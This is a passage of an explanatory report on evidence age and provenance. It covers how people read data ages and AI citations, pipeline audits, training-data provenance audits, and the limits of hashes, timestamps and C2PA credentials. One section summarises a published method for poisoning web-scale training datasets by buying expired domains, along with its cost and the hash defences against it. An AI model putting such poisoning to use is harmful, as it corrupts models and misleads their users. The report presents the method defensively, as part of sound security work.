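| Age in minutes | 93.4% | 2.0 seconds |
| Clock face with the delay in red | 74.6% | 2.6 seconds |
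| Two times to subtract | 74.3% | 3.4 seconds |

This supports showing ages instead of dates on the city's tablet. However, the students had nothing else to do and knew the task was about time, so the experiment measured whether people can read an age, not whether they notice it.

Someone who reads the age correctly can still misjudge its effect. In Hua's second experiment, about 30 pilots and student pilots had to work out from an old image where a storm was now and where it would be later. They tended to underestimate their current distance from the storm, which errs on the side of safety. But when the delay was long and the storm was fast, they overestimated their future distance, which is dangerous.

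Pilots may also not know about the delay. Hughes (2018), a writer for the FAA, reports that most pilots who tried a demonstration simulator at an air show did not know about such delays and other limits of cockpit weather displays. According to Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, it is unlikely that any current pilot is unaware of the delay, yet some pilots with these displays still fly into thunderstorms. If that is right, more guidance alone will not solve the problem.

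### Whether people check sources

People also seem to rarely open the sources cited in AI answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed web browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. However, the researchers tracked only the first three sources, and many everyday searches are not worth checking.

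People check citations more often in experiments, but still not often. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked them in just under 10% of cases. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several AI systems and found that people clicked on or hovered over references less than 25% of the time on every system. They were satisfied with the answers anyway, even on systems with less accurate references.

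People who trust an AI system most have the greatest need to check its evidence, but they may be the least likely to do so. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants used an AI system to help them fact-check. Those who trusted it more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the evidence less (−0.29). The second relationship is weak, since trust explained only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence.

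Citing a source can raise people's trust even if nobody checks it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, who rated AI answers to questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links increased trust by about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Using coloured highlighting to show the AI's confidence reduced trust, whether that confidence was high or low.

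Participants in that experiment did not see the age of the evidence, but a date, like a link, could make an answer look well documented to someone who never reads it. The experiment also measured trust and willingness to share an answer, rather than decisions with real consequences.

Evidence within the answer seems to work better than a link. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which putting evidence behind a dropdown button led people to engage more with sources. This supports putting the evidence's age on the same line as the claim, as the city's tablet does.

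### Why a display is not enough, and why blocks also fail

These experiments show that relying on a displayed date as the only safeguard is risky. Busy people stop working out how old the evidence is, and people who trust the system look at its evidence less. Warnings attract more attention than a date, but repeated warnings can lose their effect (*warning fatigue*). None of these experiments measured how quickly that happens with warnings about age.

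The recheck rule makes such fatigue likely. For buildings that have just reached the threshold of 16.7%, five out of six warnings are for buildings that have not changed. The six checks take six hours, as much time as the one error they prevent would have wasted. An official who has found nothing wrong five times in a row may skip the next check. The city can reduce this risk by sending routine rechecks to office staff and showing warnings on the tablet only when they would change what a crew does.

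Automatic blocks work even when nobody is paying attention, but they fail when new data is scarce. The labels for all 5,000 warehouses in the 2021 image reached their age limit on the same day. If inspectors can visit 20 warehouses a week, checking them all takes 4.8 years, slightly longer than the 4.6 years that a label lasts. The first warehouses will need another visit before the inspectors reach the last ones, and a strict block would hide thousands of labels in the meantime, most of them correct. A better policy is to keep the labels visible with their ages and start with the buildings where the chance of a change times the harm from an error is highest.

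Blocks also fail when someone has to act immediately. A pilot who is low on fuel cannot circle until a weather station is repaired. Aviation rules deal with this in stages. If the local pressure setting is unavailable, the approach instructions may name another station, as in "use Springfield, MO altimeter setting", an example from an FAA meeting record. The pilot must then adjust the lowest height allowed on the approach. A pilot with neither setting may not use the approach, according to Flying's *Altimeters on Approach*, but on a private flight may depart from the rules in an absolute emergency.

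The city could copy this arrangement. When a record expires, the service would look for a named substitute, such as the meter. If there is none, it would change "warehouse" to "use unknown, warehouse in June 2021" and display an instruction for the crew to search if they safely can. An expired "dwelling" record should still count as possibly occupied, because an unnecessary search is usually a smaller mistake than leaving someone inside. For less urgent decisions, the service can block the old label but let a named official override the block and record the reason.

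## Checking that dates and sources are complete and genuine

The age limits and warnings in the city's service work only if the dates in its records are right. If a clerk enters the January 2024 inspection as January 2026, it will pass every age check. The city therefore has to test whether dates and sources are present and correct, and make them hard to falsify.

### Auditing a running pipeline

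The auditor, preferably someone who did not build the pipeline, starts by tracing each output in a random sample from last month back to the original observation. An output counts as traceable only if the auditor finds the inspector's report or the photograph itself, with its date. Looking up the date in the city's table is not enough, because that would compare the table with itself.

The auditor should also note how each date was established. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a popular archive of time-series datasets, tags every value with the kind of evidence behind it, such as a source text or the auditor's own inference. It marks an entry "unknown" when the sources don't contain the answer, and counts a "fluent but unsupported account" of a dataset's origin as a defect. This rule is especially useful when a language model traces the origins, since it can write a plausible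 one for any dataset.

Next, the auditor inserts test records and follows them through the pipeline. An invented building might have an observation time of 3 March 2019, a valid time that starts on 7 May 2018 and a load time of 5 October 2026. Because the dates are all different, the auditor can tell which field the date on the tablet came from. Other test records should cover difficult cases, such as an undated floor plan or a report that arrives after a newer one. The auditor should run these tests in a separate copy of the pipeline, because test records in the live one could send a fire crew to a building that does not exist.

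Finally, the auditor changes one source in that copy and compares all outputs before and after. For example, if the auditor withdraws the meter reading for the crew's building, the answer "occupied" should stay the same, but its date should fall back to 10 June 2021 under the date rule described earlier. A test that compares only the answers would not detect a date that failed to change. If an output changes but its lineage does not include the meter, the lineage is incomplete.

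The results give three measures:

traceable share = outputs with a traceable evidence date / outputs sampled

date error = evidence age − apparent age

correction reach = dependent outputs that report the correction / all dependent outputs

Suppose the auditor can trace 150 of 200 sampled outputs. The traceable share is 75%, with a 95% interval of 69% to 80% (by Wilson's method, which suits proportions). The city has clearly missed a target of 90%, but a result of 78% next year would not show that it had improved. The auditor would need to sample about 800 outputs to halve the width of the interval.

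Suppose 120 of the 150 traceable outputs have the right date, 24 are five days off because they use an inspection's load time, and 6 are 632 days off because they use the aerial image's load time. The mean error is 26 days, but no output is off by that amount. The largest error and the share of outputs above some limit are more informative. Here, 4% have an error of more than a year. The errors in the other 50 outputs can't be measured because those outputs can't be traced, and some may be larger.

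Suppose 40 outputs, including street totals and briefings, depend on the meter reading. If 28 of them show that the reading was withdrawn, the correction reach is 70%. For the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab, the correction reach was apparently zero, because the note never reached the target database.

An audit can also have faults. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) checked whether the quotations behind 470 test questions appeared in the company filings they came from. It verified 416, found 5 missing and could not check 49. The success rate is 98.8% without the uncheckable items and 88.5% with them, so an auditor should publish all three counts. The paper also reports that the audit software had never opened the source for 150 items. Another 31 quotations were missing from the extract that the model received, which suggests that the city should also check whether dates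 in the inspector's report appear in the passage the model reads.

Planting errors is a good way to find faults in checks. *LIC-Audit* (2026) traced 353 published results on image compression to their source files. It tested its checks by planting moved metadata, a wrong dataset label and a single altered value, and the checks detected all of them.

### What audits of training data have found

In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), the best-known audit of this kind, Mahari, Chen and colleagues worked with legal experts to trace 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models and compare each dataset's licence with the licence listed for it on three popular websites.

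| Website | No licence listed | Listing too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

Checking the original sources reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed but had been lost before it reached the websites. Contributors also often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

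The last column also counts datasets with no listed licence whose creators had restricted their use. These are 374 of the 544 cases on GitHub. The other 170 were labelled as allowing commercial use, although their creators had forbidden it or given no licence.

Sources were also hard to recover because the original source of a text was often lost after several rounds of repackaging. Volunteers had to go through about 500 papers by hand to find out where the data came from. Even this audit could not recover observation times, and it gives the date of publication under "time of collection". A text cannot be newer than that date, but it can be much older, and the sources include Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly very old books.

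In a larger audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) followed the records from datasets and models on Hugging Face to the applications built on them. They could link only 39,942 of 152,246 models to a training dataset, either directly or through an earlier model. Almost a fifth of the dataset names that developers gave matched nothing on the site.

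They then checked datasets and models with permissive licences, which typically let anyone reuse the work as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notice. They found that 96.5% of the datasets lacked the licence text. When a dataset came with a complete notice, 28% of the models trained on it kept that notice, and only 6% of applications kept the notice of a model they used. Dates have to be passed from dataset to model to application in the same way. Developers have a legal reason to keep the notices but usually none to keep observation times, so the dates are probably lost at least as often.

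*VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known collections of medical scans. They averaged 0.4 points out of 5 for provenance, and none recorded in machine-readable form when a doctor had labelled an image. Low scores were likely because *VIDS* scores older datasets against a standard it proposes itself, but the dates are missing whichever standard is used.

Software can find missing dates and sources automatically. *SetGo* (2026) checks a dataset's description against one of three levels of strictness, and the strictest requires complete provenance. This kind of check can detect an empty date field but not a made-up date.

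### What hashes, signatures and timestamps prove

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes even one pixel of the aerial image, its hash will be different. If the city stores the hash on the day the image arrives, it can later check that the file is still the same. The check does not reveal errors that were already in the file when it arrived, and it fails if an intruder can replace both the file and the stored hash.

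A *digital signature* links a report to a person or organisation. The inspector's software computes the signature from the report's hash and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate links the public key to the inspector's name. A valid signature shows that someone with the inspector's key signed exactly this report, and so identifies who asserted the date. The signature is still valid if the inspector wrote down the wrong day, whether by mistake or to hide a missed visit.

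A *trusted timestamp* adds an independent clock. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out the usual method in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, also known as RFC 3161:

1. The city computes the hash of the report and sends only the hash to a timestamping authority.
2. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result.
3. The city checks the signature and the hash, and stores the timestamp with the report.

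The timestamping authority never sees the report, and the protocol forbids it from naming the requester in the timestamp. The timestamp proves that the report existed before a certain time. For example, if a fire breaks out in March, nobody can write a report afterwards and pretend it existed in January.

But the timestamp does not show how old the report was when it was stamped. The city could have the 2021 photograph timestamped tomorrow, and the timestamp would be genuine. This is the more important weakness when judging the age of evidence, because the usual danger is mistaking old evidence for new.

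Showing that a photograph is no older than a certain day requires something in the picture that nobody could have known earlier, such as the front page of that day's newspaper. The city could send its inspector a random code on the morning of the visit, and the inspector could photograph it at the front door. The code and a timestamp from that evening would together narrow the observation time to one day, unless someone had edited the code into an old picture.

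The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, combines these methods in the content credentials mentioned in the first section. In its specification, *Content Credentials*, the signed statements form a *manifest*, and hashes tie the manifest to the file.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
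| Hash | The file has not changed since someone computed the hash | Who made it, when, and whether it is true |
| Signature | Someone with a certain key signed this file | Whether the date is right, and whether someone stole the key |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed before a certain time | How much older it is |
| C2PA manifest | A certain signer made these statements about the file | Whether they are true and complete |

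*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a manifest cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. A camera pointed at a good print of the 2021 photograph would sign the new image with today's date. The camera's clock may also be wrong. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes taking the time from protected hardware, so that someone who has taken over the camera's ordinary software cannot change it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues conclude in a Microsoft report, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance without such protection.

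### Where content credentials fail

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested C2PA and found that it does not deliver what it promises. They advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace the timestamp on a signature, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. The checking software then displays the new date without a warning. An honest timestamping authority issues only the current time, so a replacement timestamp from one would make an old picture look newly signed. C2PA keeps a list of trusted timestamping authorities (C2PA, 2025), but that would not prevent the attack, because the replacement can come from an authority on the list. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting a timestamped statement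 inside the signed data instead.

The researchers also found problems with location and with stolen or misused keys. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS position outside the protected part of the file, so they could change it without breaking the signature. After someone showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid.

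Credentials can also expire. According to C2PA's specification, signatures with trusted timestamps can be validated "indefinitely", but an image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A city that wants to examine a decision after several years should therefore save the result of the check with the file. Golaszewski and colleagues note that the full study led to some improvements in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the specification. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

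Many credentials never reach the viewer. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large social platforms, and all eight removed the marker that disclosed its origin, according to a copy of the Post's article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a notice, which was hidden in the video's description.

Platforms did little better in a broader test. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which dates the test to March 2026, attributes some of the failures to platforms that read one company's metadata and ignore another's. Both tests covered labels for AI content, but a platform that deletes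 the manifest also deletes any date in it.

One remedy is to put an invisible watermark in the picture, carrying an identifier that links to a stored copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues consider this combination the most promising. A simpler option for the city's aerial images is to get the original files from the supplier, never from a website that has processed them.

### When the page behind an address changes

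Some datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because including the images would take too much space or raise copyright problems. Everyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the images again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can buy expired domain names from the list and decide what later users will download from those addresses. The list looks the same, but some of the images may now be ones the attacker chose to make the model learn something false, which is a form of *data poisoning*. They estimated that in 2023, $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. At the time, they knew of no real attack of this kind.

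Hashes keep images that have changed since a dataset was created from being used. The dataset's creators publish the hash of each image as they first saw it, and the downloading program discards any image with a different hash. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, the maintainers of six added hashes.

A hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes a picture. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them probably harmless. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but attackers can fool them.

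Even without an attacker, a changed page creates a problem with dates. The caption describes the 2018 picture but the program downloads the 2023 one, so one training example contains evidence from two dates. Lists of fraudulent websites have the same problem. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) looked up 50 websites from datasets of scam and spam messages and found that nearly all were now harmless. A model trained on their current content would learn that ordinary pages are scams.

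A hash cannot detect false text that was already on the page when the dataset's creators first saw it, because the hash will match that text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that text in public comment sections can reach training data. About 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl had such comments.

### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025 the American National Security Agency published guidance on protecting AI data, together with the FBI and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. NSA (2025) recommends hashing all raw data, checking the hash at every download, and having whoever changes the data sign the change. It also recommends that organisations record the origin of their data and every change to it in a signed, append-only ledger. Under the guidance, developers should check the database's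 certificate before each training run and stop the run if the check fails.

In a common design for such a ledger, each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone alters the entry for the January 2024 inspection, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The city's own administrator could still recompute the whole chain to hide a change, so the city should have an outside authority timestamp the latest hash every evening. Each timestamp makes later changes to any entry up to that point detectable.

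Data collected from the open web has no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but it is poor at catching outdated information, because an old figure that dozens of websites have copied would easily pass.

The guidance is voluntary. It treats missing or altered metadata as a security risk, and describes good metadata as covering the data's structure, purpose and collection methods. An organisation could follow that description closely without recording when any observation was made.

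### What the checks cost

Hashes take up little space. A SHA-256 hash, the kind the datasets above use, is 32 bytes long, so hashes for 10 million records take up 320 MB. Keeping the originals takes more space. In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, the complete filings took up 60.5 MB, about 80 times as much as the 0.76 MB of extracts shown to the model. The extra storage hardly matters for text, but it does for a city that keeps every aerial image at full resolution.

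Staff time is probably the largest expense. If tracing one output takes 15 minutes, a sample of 200 takes 50 hours, and the more precise sample of 800 takes 200 hours. The tests described earlier showed that recording lineage for each row can make tracing much faster with little extra computation. A small city could audit 200 outputs once a year and rerun the automatic tests whenever engineers change the pipeline.

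Provenance can also endanger people. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a 2026 report by the human rights organisation WITNESS, examines how provenance systems could expose journalists and activists. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells one of the report's scenarios, in which a filmmaker's editing software attaches her account details to every file she exports. The setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened.

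Removing the name may not be enough to protect privacy. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares this report with the study by Golaszewski and colleagues. Even if a camera uses a new certificate for each photo, other details in the manifests can link the photos to the same device. Checking a file can also reveal information about the user, because a website that verifies uploads receives the whole file, the user's internet address and the time of the check.

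Organisations with confidential sources can let an outsider audit them without publishing the sources. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which deals with drug safety data, lists confidential reviews, secure computer environments and reports that contain only totals as ways to do this. These methods would also work for the city or a military command. A cleared auditor would check the original reports, and everyone else would learn only what share of outputs had a traceable date and how large the errors were.

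The people who use an output still need the date of its evidence, but sometimes the date alone reveals who the source is. If only one tenant was at home on 15 January 2024, the landlord can work out who let the inspector in. The city can give fire crews and auditors the exact day and show the public only the month.
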